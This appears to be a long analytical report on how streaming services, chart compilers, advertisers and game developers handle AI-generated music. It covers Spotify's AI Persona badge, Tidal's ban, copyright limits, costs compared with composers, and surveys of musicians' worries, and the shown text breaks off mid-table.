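Anyone who manages a profile can declare it an AI persona through Spotify for Artists, the company's account tool for musicians. Spotify's staff also check profile names and pictures for photorealistic people who appear to be AI-generated, using "AI investigative tools", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*. They started with artists whose audiences exceed certain thresholds. Spotify did not give the thresholds, but said they would cover the vast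 majority of the profiles that users visit.

If the reviewers decide that a profile is an AI persona, Spotify notifies the artist, who can declare it or appeal. The badge has two versions, "AI Persona" and "Likely AI Persona", according to Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*. The second apparently marks profiles that Spotify identified without the artist declaring them. Listeners can tap the badge to see whether the artist declared the persona or Spotify identified it.

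Spotify's AI persona badges were due to appear from mid-September in the mobile app, on the artist's profile, in search results and beside songs in playlists. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) reports that Spotify had put them on thousands of profiles by 20 October.

For most AI acts, the exclusion from recommendations will matter more than the badge. Spotify's editors and software will not suggest a persona's songs except to listeners who have chosen to follow AI personas. Other listeners should no longer hear a badged singer when their Olivia Dean playlist ends. Anyone can still search for the songs and play them, and the owner still earns the normal royalties.

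Spotify bases its AI badge on who the artist appears to be, not on how the music was made. A man who uploads a hundred songs from Suno under his own photograph would not get a badge. *Spotify to start tagging AI artists on the platform*, an article on the music site Nialler9, calls it a "glaring problem" that AI-generated songs can escape the badge this way. Session musicians who hide behind an AI-generated portrait could get one. Xania Monet would probably get one too, because the singer in the pictures is invented, even though a real woman writes the lyrics.

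Spotify argues that artists use AI in many different ways, but that it can determine whether a profile represents an actual human. This argument has some merit, because the published detectors have trouble with songs that are partly human, and a service that excluded every song with some AI in it would exclude many ordinary musicians. But the reviewers look for photorealistic people, so an operator might avoid the badge by replacing the singer's portrait with a drawing or a landscape.

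The Velvet Sundown's creators circulated AI-generated photographs of imaginary musicians (Fortune, 2026). The badge is well suited to countering that kind of deception, but it would have done little about the same recordings under a plain album cover.

Spotify's AI Credits let artists state how they used AI in a song. Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of these credits a day. The credits also cover songs in which AI did only a small part of the work, while Deezer alone detects about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Many uploaders therefore probably don't disclose their use of AI. They have little reason to if they expect listeners to skip a song marked as AI.

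Spotify also verifies human artists with a "Verified by Spotify" mark, which it introduced in April and had given to 300,000 artists by October, according to Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'*. Musicians who use AI can qualify as long as they present themselves honestly. Spotify says the verified profiles include more than 99% of the artists whom listeners actively search for. That figure doesn't cover artists whom listeners find without searching, which is how most people came across Sienna Rose.

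### The 75 million tracks that Spotify removed

In its October progress report, Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million tracks and excluded more than 50 million others from recommendations, though listeners can still find and play the excluded tracks. Both groups are much larger than any the AI Persona badge has affected so far. News reports often describe all these tracks as AI music.

Spotify's own term was "slop or spam", but Paul's headline for Rolling Stone UK adds "AI-generated", and *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) calls the 50 million "AI slop and spam". Spotify removed the 75 million for serious or repeated violations of its rules. It chose the 50 million by combining data on what listeners skipped or complained about with upload patterns, track information and the results of several outside AI detectors. A person can break the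 rules against duplicates or artificially short tracks without using AI, for example by uploading the same recording of rain under 500 titles.

Counts from other services also suggest that much of the 75 million was not AI music. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025. Tidal has flagged 29 million, according to Houghton's report on its ban, or 27 million, according to Resnikoff (2026) in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*. If most of the tracks Spotify removed were AI music, it removed more than 37.5 million AI tracks, which is more than Tidal has flagged and nearly three times as many as Deezer detected in 2025. That is possible, because Spotify probably receives some music that the others don't. But the full 75 million is more than all the music Deezer receives in a year, which is about 62 million tracks, or 170,000 a day.

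It is also unclear when Spotify removed them. In September 2025, the company announced that it had removed more than 75 million spammy tracks in the previous 12 months. The October 2026 figure could be another 75 million or a repeat of the earlier total. Unless Spotify confirms that the two figures are separate, adding them could count the same tracks twice.

### What the other services do

Apple Music launched a tagging system in March 2026 that depends on labels and distributors to declare AI music. The label covers music in which AI played a "material role", according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. It describes the recording, whereas Spotify's badge describes the artist, so it applies to a generated song even if the singer's name and photograph are real. The system relies on suppliers being honest and knowing how the songs were made,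 but a distributor that delivers thousands of songs a day from strangers may not know.

Deezer has tagged AI-generated music for listeners since June 2025, using its own detector. It keeps tagged songs out of algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists, and users can hide them. Genuine plays of these songs still earn royalties. Deezer applies the tag to whole albums, which it says reduces errors, but listeners can't tell from the tag whether every song on an album is AI-generated.

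In June 2026, Tidal began tagging tracks it identified as fully AI-generated and refusing to pay royalties on them. Listeners could still play them. On 24 November, it announced that it would start removing the tracks on 9 December and reject new ones. It will still accept music made with AI assistance.

| Service | Who identifies AI music | What the label describes | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
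| Spotify | The artist or Spotify's reviewers | The artist's identity | No recommendations by default; normal royalties |
| Apple Music | Labels and distributors | The recording | |
| Deezer | Deezer's detector | The album | No recommendations; no royalties for fake plays; some removals |
| Tidal, from June | Tidal's detector | The recording | No royalties |
| Tidal, from 9 December | Tidal's detector | | Removal |
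| Qobuz | Qobuz's detector | The recording | Removal for impersonation or fake plays |

Streaming services can treat the same song differently. If someone released a fully AI-generated ballad under their real name and photograph, Spotify would still recommend it unless the spam filter caught it. Apple Music would label it if the distributor declared the use of AI. Deezer would tag it and stop recommending it, and Tidal would delete it.

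Detection errors have the most serious consequences under Tidal's ban, because a wrongly flagged musician loses listeners as well as income. If a detector wrongly flags one human-made track in 10,000, the rate Deezer claims not to exceed, the ban would remove up to 10,000 human-made tracks for every 100 million checked. Tidal also has to decide what counts as fully AI-generated. A singer who records her own vocals over a generated backing track should be safe under the policy, but the published detectors can't reliably tell such a song from a fully generated one.

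Services may soon share terms for these distinctions. In July the record-industry bodies RIAA and IFPI proposed two voluntary tags, "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The European Union's labelling rules, in force since 2 August, are compulsory but concern deepfakes, which the European Commission says include audio that mimics a real artist's voice. It is much less clear whether deepfakes also include the voice of a singer who never existed and imitates no particular artist.

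### Charts

Chart compilers made their own decisions about AI music, because a place in the charts brings a song attention even if it brings no money. In January 2026, the compilers of Sweden's official chart excluded "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you are not mine") by the AI act Jacub. Such an exclusion affects only whether a song can be called a national hit. It doesn't remove the song from streaming services or stop its royalties.

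Other countries have since adopted similar rules. On 29 July the three major record companies and several independents proposed that official charts admit a recording only if it was lawfully made, is "substantially human-made" and raises no concerns about fake plays. According to Music Business Worldwide, IFPI has begun applying these principles to the charts it runs in the Middle East, North Africa and parts of Latin America, and is extending them to more than 20 others, including those in Australia and Germany.

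The companies behind the proposal are not neutral, because they compete with AI acts for chart places. The proposal's conditions do treat fake streams and AI generation as separate problems, though. Bot streams would disqualify even a song with a human singer, and a generated song could fail even if millions of people had chosen to play it.

"Substantially human-made" is hard to define. The second version of Haven's "I Run" should meet that standard because it has human vocals. For Xania Monet, the answer depends on how much the lyrics count. Billboard uses Deezer's software to identify AI-generated songs on its charts, but such software only detects traces of AI in the audio and can't measure how much a person contributed.

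These principles would not have affected Sienna Rose's best-known achievement, a place on the Viral 50, because that is Spotify's own list and not an official chart. Spotify did not mention the list in its August announcement.

### Did the rules cause Sienna Rose's decline?

By the time Deezer told reporters that it had tagged most of Sienna Rose's albums, its exclusion already applied to them. This would have limited her audience on Deezer, but it had no direct effect on Spotify, where she had millions of listeners.

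It is not publicly known whether Spotify has badged Sienna Rose. The most recent evidence is Houghton's (2026) *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, which summarises an investigation that The Guardian published on 7 December. Houghton lists Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue among the acts whose releases can have an AI label on one service and none on another, but doesn't specify which services label Rose. Her profile seems to fit Spotify's criteria, since it showed realistic pictures of a woman whom nobody has been able to find, and even 438,000 monthly listeners is a large audience.

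The badge came too late to explain most of the decline. Sienna Rose had already lost about 90% of her listeners by early September, and the first badges were not due until the middle of that month.

Spotify may have reduced her recommendations earlier, without a badge. McNeal reports that the company updated its recommendation system several times in the six months before 20 October (from around late April) to favour music by human artists. According to Tubefilter (2026), a Spotify executive said in July that the company tags "slop, spam, low-effort content" and removes it completely from recommendations. Someone who releases ten albums in four months might well fit that description, but the spam filter Spotify announced for autumn 2025 evidently didn't stop her from becoming popular that winter.

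Knowing when she lost listeners would help separate these explanations, but there is no known count from her profile between March and September. The later changes could account for most of the loss if she still had three million listeners in mid-April, but they can't have mattered much if she had already fallen below a million by then. An ordinary decline after a viral hit is also possible in either case.

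Spotify's records of where her plays came from could show whether a policy change or a loss of interest caused the decline. A policy change would appear as a sudden drop in plays from recommendations, while plays from searches and personal playlists stayed about the same. If people had lost interest, plays from all of these sources would probably have fallen gradually.

If she has the badge, a new count of her listeners could at least test its effect. Between 29 January and early September, her audience shrank by an average of about 27% a month. At that pace, and without any new exclusion, she would have about 170,000 monthly listeners in early December. A count of 20,000 would be fairly good evidence that the badge had driven people away, especially as such declines usually slow once only the most loyal listeners remain, but a count close to 170,000 would be no evidence of that.

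### Songs that still have no label

The Guardian's investigation drew on a leaked report from one of the three major record companies, which the newspaper did not name. The report listed AI-generated tracks with millions of plays that had no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer or Tidal. It rated Deezer as the most consistent.

A major label has an interest in making the services look lax, and a list of missed songs doesn't show what proportion they miss. But the services' responses suggest the complaint was at least partly right. YouTube updated the tracks the newspaper had pointed out, and Apple said it was asking the labels and distributors concerned to review the songs and add AI tags.

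Deezer replied that some uploaders use tools to remove the traces its software looks for, and that a future update would probably catch these songs. This fits the published tests, and means that the detector will usually miss some recent songs. Spotify had similarly acknowledged in October that AI detection "will only get harder as generative AI evolves".

Spotify told The Guardian that it doesn't promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists. That goes further than the rule it announced in August, which covers artists with invented identities but not real people who upload generated songs. Spotify also said that it labels AI personas only when listeners might mistake them for humans. Yet some of the acts the newspaper had pointed out presented themselves as human and still had no badge when the article appeared. They may have been below the audience thresholds or awaiting review,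 but the missing badges could have misled listeners into thinking the singers were real.

Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, called the services' approach "very permissive" and said they still rely too much on uploaders to disclose their use of AI. His criticism applies most clearly to Apple's tags and Spotify's AI Credits, less to the AI Persona badge, which Spotify can impose, and hardly at all to Deezer.

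Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, a former head of the industry body UK Music, rejected the argument that AI music is too difficult to police. He cited Deezer's withholding of royalties, YouTube's tools against fakes and Tidal's upcoming ban. Deezer's record partly supports him, since the service identifies tens of thousands of AI tracks a day but still misses some. Tidal's ban had not yet begun when he cited it, so it showed only that the service was willing to try. Tom Morrison, a Liberal Democrat member of the British Parliament, instead wanted the government to act, through a national investigation and faster copyright reform, aimed at song generators such as Suno.

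## Documented uses of AI music in advertisements and games

Spotify's badge and Tidal's ban don't apply to television commercials or games, whose makers often don't have to disclose where the music came from. The best evidence about AI music in commercials and games therefore comes from companies that acknowledged using AI, some only after customers had found out.

### Four advertisements

In July 2025, the fast-food chain Popeyes released a rap video mocking McDonald's, which had announced the return of its Snack Wrap one day after Popeyes launched a similar product. According to TechRadar's *Popeyes drops AI-powered diss track against McDonald's, and the results are hilarious*, the filmmaker PJ Accetturo wrote the script and worked on the lyrics and song with Suno, and other people helped to fine-tune the track. He made the visuals with Google's video generator Veo 3 after scrapping his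 earlier work with less than three days left. A joke about a rival's announcement soon goes stale, so speed was probably a large part of AI's appeal. TechRadar's reviewer enjoyed the result, while Daily Dot found viewers who were unimpressed.

The soft-drink brand Slice used far more AI music. In early summer 2025 its agency, BarkleyOKRP, leased a radio frequency in Los Angeles for a month and ran a station called The Fizz, which imitated 1990s radio. According to Google's marketing site, Think with Google, the agency produced more than 40 songs and three hours of programming with two synthetic presenters. It used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to write the lyrics, titles and band histories. The first lyrics resembled jingles, so the team gave Gemini feedback until the lyrics sounded more like hits of the period. The agency also sent the songs, ten at a time, to two musicologists, who checked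 them for legal problems. Google's account doesn't name the program that generated the music.

Slice had a fraction of its competitors' budgets and very little time. David Sullivan, a consultant on the campaign, pointed out how hard it would be to write 40 good songs in three weeks, about two a day. The station had 180,000 radio listeners and 45,700 online streams. The campaign's largest figure, 119 million impressions, includes press coverage and paid advertising, so most of the people reached may never have heard a song. Google was promoting its own products and does not quote any listeners. BarkleyOKRP calls the station a "proof of concept".

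The South African agency M+C Saatchi Abel turned one script into 17 songs advertising Standard Bank's app, in genres from amapiano to country rock. It placed them on YouTube Music, hoping that an advertisement in the style of a user's playlist would feel less like an interruption. In some versions, a voice sings the bank's legal disclaimer as reggae or jazz. Press Portal's *The Undercover Ad Uses AI Generated Songs to Promote Standard Bank* (2025) quotes the agency's Rory MacRobert as saying that AI generated all the music, which took thousands of prompts. He didn't name the AI program. The credits list copywriters, an art director and account managers, but no composer or musician.

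The agency reported more than 40 million impressions against a target of 10 million, and app downloads at 110% of the goal. Up to 40% of people kept watching, compared with an industry benchmark of 15%, though "up to" suggests this was the best result rather than the average. The campaign seems to have worked, but the agency reported no comparison with human-made songs, so these results don't show whether the AI music helped.

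D'Addario, an American maker of guitar strings, says it did not know it was using AI music. In the summer of 2026, guitarists accused it of using Suno for a metal track in a video advertising its NYXL HD strings. D'Addario denied this and published the project file the track's creator had supplied. Guitar World's *D’Addario admits generative AI was used in controversial string demo video* reports that people compared the file with the finished track and found that the tempo and melody differed. The company then blamed AI mixing and mastering tools, which adjust the sound of a finished performance. LANDR, which makes one of those tools, confirmed that such tools could not have caused these changes. In August, D'Addario admitted that someone had used Suno Studio to "regenerate the original track".

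Two YouTubers, Danny Sapko and Rhett Shull, publicised the case, and D'Addario apologised for deleting critical comments. Yvette Young and Mike Dawes, two musicians associated with the brand, had defended it, according to MusicRadar's *We got this wrong… We do not support AI-generated music*. The company now requires employees and suppliers to disclose any use of generative AI. Surveys of companies about AI music will miss cases like this, where the buyer doesn't know the music is AI-generated.

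### From brief to delivery

An airline that wants original music for a 30-second television commercial might have its advertising agency write a brief that gives the mood, the length, the moments the music should emphasise, a reference song, the budget, and where and for how long the commercial will run. According to Fortune (2024), Hallwood Media received such briefs every week in 2024 and passed them to artists. Hallwood later signed the AI act Xania Monet.

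Composers answer the brief with demos, rough versions made mostly on a computer. The client chooses one and asks for changes. Some are matters of taste, such as a softer piano, and others follow from changes to the film. If the music runs at 120 beats per minute with four beats to the bar, and the aircraft appears at 22 seconds, it appears exactly at the end of the eleventh bar. If the editor then moves the aircraft to 21 seconds, the composer has to either raise the tempo to about 126 to fit the same 44 beats or rewrite the passage.

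After the client approves the music, singers and musicians replace the parts played by computer, and an engineer mixes the recording. The composer delivers the 30-second version, shorter cuts for online use, a version without vocals, and often the stems, which are separate recordings of each instrument or group of instruments. The composer and client sign a contract, and a collecting society receives the details it needs to pay performance royalties.

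With a song generator, the agency can enter the brief as a prompt and have several demos within minutes. Since each demo is a finished recording, the agency can skip the studio and most of the mixing. It can also use the generator for some revisions. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno's version 6 accepts text, audio, images and video as input, and can change a single lyric or chorus on request. People still write the brief, choose among the results, fit the music to the film and check the rights.

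Some agencies use a generator for the demo and then hire a composer to finish the work. Antony Partos, co-founder of the Sydney studio Sonar Music, says advertising companies have asked his firm to recreate generated tracks that their clients had already approved. He recalls the request as "you need to copy it for us" in The Queenslander's *Artful Dodger soundtrack composer asked to fix AI music* (2026). He won't name the brands but says they include fast-food outlets and streaming platforms. Cornel Wilczek, vice president of the Australian Guild of Screen Composers, says most of the calls he received in 2025 were requests to make generated tracks sound more human.

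In these jobs the composer still performs and records the music, but someone else has already used a generator to create the tune. Agencies may hire composers because the generated tracks are too poor to broadcast, as one caller told Wilczek about Suno. Partos worries that composers are hired to lend legitimacy to music generated from copyrighted work. Both explanations could be true, and two composers' experience cannot show how common the practice is.

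### What each option costs

Public prices are approximate because fees depend on the country, the medium and how long the advertisement runs. *AI Jingles and Ad Music*, a guide from AI Magicx, a company with an interest in selling AI tools, puts custom advertising music at $5,000 to $50,000 or more, and a Suno subscription at $10 to $30 a month. *In a World of Cheap Music, What's Valuable?*, by the music studio Antfood, mentions a $600 stock track. At the top of the market, one of Hallwood Media's clients made $200,000 from a jingle that aired nationwide.

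These prices allow a comparison for one track and for a campaign with 17, like Standard Bank's.

| Option | One track | 17 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Custom music at the lowest price | $5,000 | $85,000 |
| Library licences at $600 each | $600 | $10,200 |
| One month of Suno at the highest price | $30 | $30 |

Buyers also have to pay someone to write the prompts and listen to the results. If an agency needed 3,000 prompts and spent two minutes on each, the work would take 100 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost $5,000, far more than the subscription. The 17 songs would still cost about half as much as the library licences and 6% as much as the cheapest custom music. For a single track, a buyer who spends a day on prompts may save little or nothing compared with a $600 licence.

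AI-generated music is cheaper but not necessarily worse. Iversen (2026) found in a survey that it could match human compositions in quality (*Generative AI-Enabled Music Generation in Marketing and Consumer Response*, bachelor's thesis, Technical University of Munich). But listeners rating a song on its own aren't judging whether it fits a film or a brand, which is much of what an advertiser pays a composer for.

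### Four games

The clearest case of AI music being withdrawn is *The Binding of Isaac*, a popular independent game. On 19 November 2026, the day *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out, the publisher and developer Nicalis released an update to the expansion *Repentance+* with a daily challenge that parodied *Grand Theft Auto VI*. A player found 14 music files in the update, including seven full songs and some intros and outros. According to *Nicalis Removed AI Music from The Binding of Isaac* (Serebrennikova, 2026), several files still had Suno's name in their metadata, the descriptive text stored inside an audio file. The game's store page had no AI disclosure.

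Edmund McMillen, who created *The Binding of Isaac*, wrote that he had "no idea" the challenge included generated music. Nicalis removed the files from the PC version on 21 November and sent the same change to the console makers. GamesRadar+'s *The Binding of Isaac removes AI-generated music from new update* notes that nobody had explained how the music got in. It is unknown whether Nicalis chose AI to save money, ran out of time, or received the tracks from a supplier who hid their origin.

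Players responded with negative reviews on Steam, the largest store for PC games. 2game.info's *The Binding of IsaacにAI生成の音楽 開発元が削除、直近の好評は54%に* (2026) lists the daily review numbers for the base game.

| Date in November 2026 (UTC) | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 163 | 7 | 4% |
| 19 | 292 | 33 | 10% |
| 20 | 273 | 294 | 52% |
| 21 | 273 | 210 | 43% |
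| 22 (part of the day) | 131 | 139 | 51% |

The expansion has its own store page, where only 8% of recent reviews were positive. Not all of this anger was about music, as the update also broke some player-made modifications, and one reviewer complained that the number of bugs had tripled. Nicalis announced the update at 23:00 UTC on 19 November, so the 20th was both the first full day with the new bugs and the day when the player posted the evidence about Suno. The daily counts therefore can't separate the two complaints, and 2game.info did not analyse the content of the reviews.

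Supertrick, the studio behind *Let It Die: Inferno*, used AI for much less. According to PC Gamer, the studio said that AI was involved in just one music track, which plays in the player's home base. An unnamed AI music editor generated each stem, and the team then edited a few by hand and rebuilt most from scratch. Kotaku noted that the studio gave no reason for using AI on the track, and PC Gamer asked how much time AI could have saved. RPG Site's critic called the track "AI slop" and missed the previous game's radio, which played songs by many real bands.

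In May 2026, Gilligames announced that musicians would gradually re-record the soundtrack of *Shady O'Grady's Overnight Sensation*, a game already on sale in an unfinished version. Varga (2026), in *Indie dev documents replacing 164 AI-assisted tracks with real musicians*, reports that all 164 tracks were "AI-assisted" and that players' feedback contributed to the decision. The developer did not name the AI program it used. Buying 164 library tracks at $600 each would have cost $98,400, which suggests why a small studio might start with generated music and pay musicians once the game has some income.

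The developer of a hobby game called *Skele-Tom* used Suno for all of its music and told players the music was AI-generated. The developer made the game for a game jam, where people build a game in a short time. Seventy people rated it and 66 left comments, according to the forum post *Do Our Opinions of Generative AI in Games Really Matter?*. The developer believes paying customers don't mind AI as long as they like the game, but Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) describes PC gamers as "obstinately hostile". Players may tolerate AI in a free experiment but object to it in a game they paid for, especially if nobody told them.

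### Music that responds to the player

Generated songs suit a menu screen or a home base, where the music can repeat, but much game music has to follow what the player does. A player might explore a cave for ten seconds or ten minutes before a fight begins, so composers write loops, whose endings lead smoothly back to their beginnings. They also deliver the music in layers that can play together. The game might play only the strings while the player explores, then add drums when an enemy approaches and brass when the fight starts.

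The layers have to match precisely in timing. At 120 beats per minute with four beats to the bar, an eight-bar loop lasts exactly 16 seconds. If the drum layer is a hundredth of a second too long, it will be a tenth of a second late after ten repetitions, which is enough for players to hear. The layers also need the same key and chords, and must sound good in any combination the game might use. Four layers that can each be on or off make 15 combinations, excluding silence.

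Song generators normally produce one mixed recording with a beginning and an end. Separation software can split it into stems, but each stem tends to retain some sound from the other instruments, and a drum part that works under loud guitars may sound thin alone. Generating each layer separately avoids this problem but makes it harder to match the layers' timing and harmony.

Current tools meet some of game composers' needs. ACE-Step, for example, can generate short loops and edit single instruments. AIVA, which composes instrumental music, can export its pieces as sheet music or MIDI, a format that stores notes instead of sound, according to AI Magicx. A composer can then change the tempo or instruments without generating the piece again. Suno Studio 2.0 also added MIDI support, according to WorldPing's *Guitar company D’Addario admits that AI music was used*, which also summarizes The Verge's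 report on that release.

Supertrick's experience suggests that generated stems can still need a lot of work. Its team had a separate stem for each part, as layered music requires, but rebuilt most of them. It is unclear from the published account whether the problem was timing, sound quality or taste. Even with perfect stems, someone has to decide when each layer enters and program the game to play it.

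### How many games and advertisers use it

Steam has the best public data on whether the use of AI music is increasing. Since January 2024, its owner Valve has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI. The current rule covers marketing material and content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", as quoted in *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds*. This includes generated soundtracks but not AI that only helped with the programming.

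*AI Disclosures*, a We Love It page that sorts Steam's AI disclosures by type, counts 72,652 games released since Steam began requiring them. Of these, 17,797 disclose some use of AI. AI music is disclosed by 3,113 games (4.3% of all the games and 17.5% of those with a disclosure), and AI images by 11,735. Among unreleased games, 2,424 (3.9%) disclose AI music.

These totals don't show a trend for music. McFerran (2026), in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, reports monthly shares for AI of any kind, from a Reddit user's analysis of more than 63,000 games. If music had always made up 17.5% of disclosures, the share of new games with AI music would have grown as follows.

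| New Steam games in | Disclosing any AI | Disclosing AI music (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| October 2025 | 26.4% | 4.6% |
| October 2026 | 49.9% | 8.7% |

Developers therefore seem to be using more AI music, though the estimates for single months could be quite wrong if music's share of disclosures has changed. Some of the early growth may also have come from developers learning about a new rule. The growth in the last year is stronger evidence, because games that used AI only for coding have not needed a disclosure since January 2026, which should have lowered the total.

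The number of games with AI music is probably higher than the number disclosed. *The Binding of Isaac* had no disclosure when players found the Suno files, and developers who expect bad reviews have a reason not to disclose AI music. However, a game with one partly generated track can count as much as a game with a fully generated soundtrack. Most new Steam games also sell few copies, so 8.7% of new games would be a much smaller share of what people play.

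For advertising, the available evidence is a single survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools to marketers. *Consumer perceptions of AI-generated music in advertising* reports that, of 205 American marketers, 8% used AI for music and another 16% used it for both music and voices, a total of 24%, or about 49 people. With a sample of this size, the true share could easily be six points higher or lower, even if the marketers were typical of their profession. The survey is undated and Adobe published no earlier round, so it can't show whether use is increasing.

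In Adobe's survey, 49% of marketers named faster production as a benefit of AI audio, and 41% named lower costs. Adobe also asked 850 consumers about AI voices or music in advertisements. 56% said it would make them less likely to buy, and the other 44% said it would make them more likely to buy or make no difference. People often respond less negatively to AI music in experiments than in surveys, so advertisers may lose fewer sales than the 56% suggests.

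### What the AI music replaced

A composer loses a commission to AI only if the company would otherwise have hired one. The most direct evidence that this happens comes from Partos and Wilczek, because the agencies that called them had previously bought original music from studios like theirs. Those agencies used AI for the writing but kept some of the recording work. The Popeyes case is less certain, because Accetturo had so little time that he might have dropped the song instead of hiring a rap producer.

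AI generators may take more work from music libraries than from composers of original music, because they make similar general-purpose tracks for less. The American composer Leo Sidran told AFP in July 2025, in remarks published by Malay Mail, that he suspected clients were using AI in place of both original music and tracks from his library. He inferred this from a slowdown in work. None of the named companies has said it cancelled a library licence.

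At D'Addario's supplier and at Supertrick, music makers used AI as part of their own work. The musician still got the job, although a client can fairly complain if it pays for a human performance and receives a generated one. At Supertrick, the AI track may have created extra work, since the team rebuilt most of the stems.

Some AI music does not replace a commission. The hobbyist behind *Skele-Tom* had no budget and would probably have used free music or none. Standard Bank might have paid for one or two songs, but 17 commissions would have cost at least $85,000 at AI Magicx's prices. BarkleyOKRP considered it too expensive to cast, photograph and produce 40 real bands for Slice, so the campaign's 40 AI songs probably replaced a few pieces of music, or perhaps one. Counting every generated track as a lost commission would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

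### Copyright, lawsuits and licences

The low price comes with legal limits. PCAM's *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, a critique of Suno by a British association of composers for advertising and other media, explains that a user's rights to a song depend on the subscription they have when they click "Create". The paid plans include a licence for commercial use. Songs made on the free plan stay non-commercial even if the user subscribes later, so an agency can't make a demo for free and subscribe once the client likes it.

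Because US copyright requires human authorship, a licence to use an AI-generated song may not include the right to stop others from using it. PCAM describes Suno's output as largely not copyrightable, even on the paid plans. Under its 2026 terms, Suno attempts to assign ownership to the user, and AIVA offers "full copyright ownership" on its higher plans, according to AI Magicx, but neither company can transfer a copyright that doesn't exist.

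How much this matters depends on how the company will use the music. Popeyes needed its song for only a few weeks, and a competitor would gain nothing by copying a rap about Popeyes. But a signature tune may last for decades. Foximusic's *Advertising Jingles* cites research published in 2026 in which several of the ten jingles that British adults recognised best were three or four decades old. An advertiser that wants such a lasting tune has good reason to pay a composer and buy the rights. Human-written lyrics can have their own copyright, so Standard Bank may own the words of its songs even if it can't own the music.

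Hiring a composer to recreate a generated track solves only part of the copyright problem, because American law treats a composition and its recording as separate works. The new recording has human performers and can be protected by copyright, but the tune may still lack a human author unless the composer changes it substantially. If the generator reproduced part of an existing song, a faithful copy released under the composer's name would reproduce that part too.

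An advertiser can infringe copyright without knowing that its music resembles an existing song. A contract for commissioned music usually includes the composer's promise that the work is original and an agreement to cover claims if it isn't. Buyers of generated music should check whether the supplier promises the same. ElevenLabs describes its Music v2 generator as trained "only on licensed data and cleared for commercial use", according to techyes' *Ai music suno udio art lawsuit*. That statement covers permission but doesn't promise to pay a customer's legal costs. If a contract does include such a promise but limits it to the fees paid, a customer on a $30 monthly plan could recover at most $360 for a year's subscription. BarkleyOKRP's musicologists were a more practical protection, because they could find a resemblance before the songs aired.

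The lawsuits over training data mainly target the companies that make generators, not their customers. An advertiser could still suffer indirectly, for example if a court ordered a supplier to withdraw a model during a campaign, or if the public associated the brand with unpaid musicians. *Guilt-free AI?* (McEvoy, 2026) describes music AI companies' growing talk of ethics and transparency as a response to a mounting backlash, and reports that buyers have trouble knowing whom to trust.

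Licensing has reduced some of these risks. Suno's version 6, released in September 2026, is its first developed under partnerships with music companies, including Warner and BMG. It blocks users from directly requesting a song in the likeness of a known artist. It is unclear from Axios' account whether all of the model's training data is licensed, and Suno still faces lawsuits from other companies. The partnerships came too late for the Popeyes song, which Accetturo made with an earlier version. In Australia, a parliamentary committee examining the use of creative work to train AI was due to report by the end of November 2026.

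## Surveys, income data and forecasts of composers' lost work

The companies known to have used AI music in advertisements and games are too few to show how much work composers have lost. Surveys, royalty records and composers' accounts cover many more people, but very little of this evidence is specifically about those who write for advertisements or games.

### What composers report

The American composer Leo Sidran told AFP in July 2025 that he and his peers had seen a sharp slowdown in work since late 2024. He thought AI was "a big part of the reason", according to Malay Mail. Sidran knows how much work he got, but clients who stop calling don't usually explain why. The peers he mentioned may have shared some of his clients, and composers who were busier than usual had less reason to say so.

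The timing fits his suspicion. PMP Strategy's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual* (2024), commissioned by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, reports that Suno had 12 million users by July 2024, who were generating about 860,000 tracks a day. But a cut in advertising budgets in late 2024 would fit the timing just as well.

Cornel Wilczek, the Australian composer whose callers wanted generated tracks to sound more human, closed his Melbourne studio, Electric Dreams, in 2025 and let seven staff go after advertising work almost stopped. His account is stronger evidence than Sidran's because a closed studio is easy to verify and the callers told him they had used Suno. But The Queenslander gives two causes, the rise of Suno and advertising budgets that shrank in the post-pandemic economy. This one case doesn't show how many of the seven jobs would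 have survived with only one of these causes.

Wilczek now works alone on film and television scores and hires freelancers when he needs them, so some of the lost salaried work may have become occasional freelance work. He says he increasingly hears AI music in television and low-budget short films too. Accounts like his show how a composer can lose work to a generator, but not how often this happens, because reporters writing about AI look for composers with a story to tell about it.

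### Surveys of songwriters and composers

In January 2026, the British collecting society PRS for Music published a survey of more than 2,630 of its members. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) reports that 79% were worried about this competition, up five percentage points from 2023, and 76% agreed that AI could harm creators' livelihoods. *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (Complete Music Update, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a separate survey by the ISM, a British musicians' association, said that unregulated generative AI threatened their living.

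These percentages measure how many musicians are worried, and neither article gives the share who had lost a commission or accepted a lower fee because of AI. A worried composer who has lost half her clients counts the same as one who has only read about Sienna Rose.

The 2,630 PRS members decided for themselves whether to answer, and those who worry about AI had more reason to, so the 79% may not represent all members. If PRS had chosen them at random, the figure would be accurate to within about two points. The rise since 2023 is also uncertain, because a different mix of people may have answered then. Complete Music Update notes that both organisations wanted to put pressure on British ministers, who were preparing their plans for AI and copyright.

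Estimates of how many musicians use AI can depend heavily on who is surveyed. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) collects several surveys on the question.

| Who ran the survey | Replies | Had used AI |
|---|---|---|
| LANDR, among users of its music software | 1,241 | 87% |
| Moises, a music app that supplied about 80% of the respondents | 1,525 | 67% |
| Teosto, the Finnish collecting society | 1,108 | 47% |
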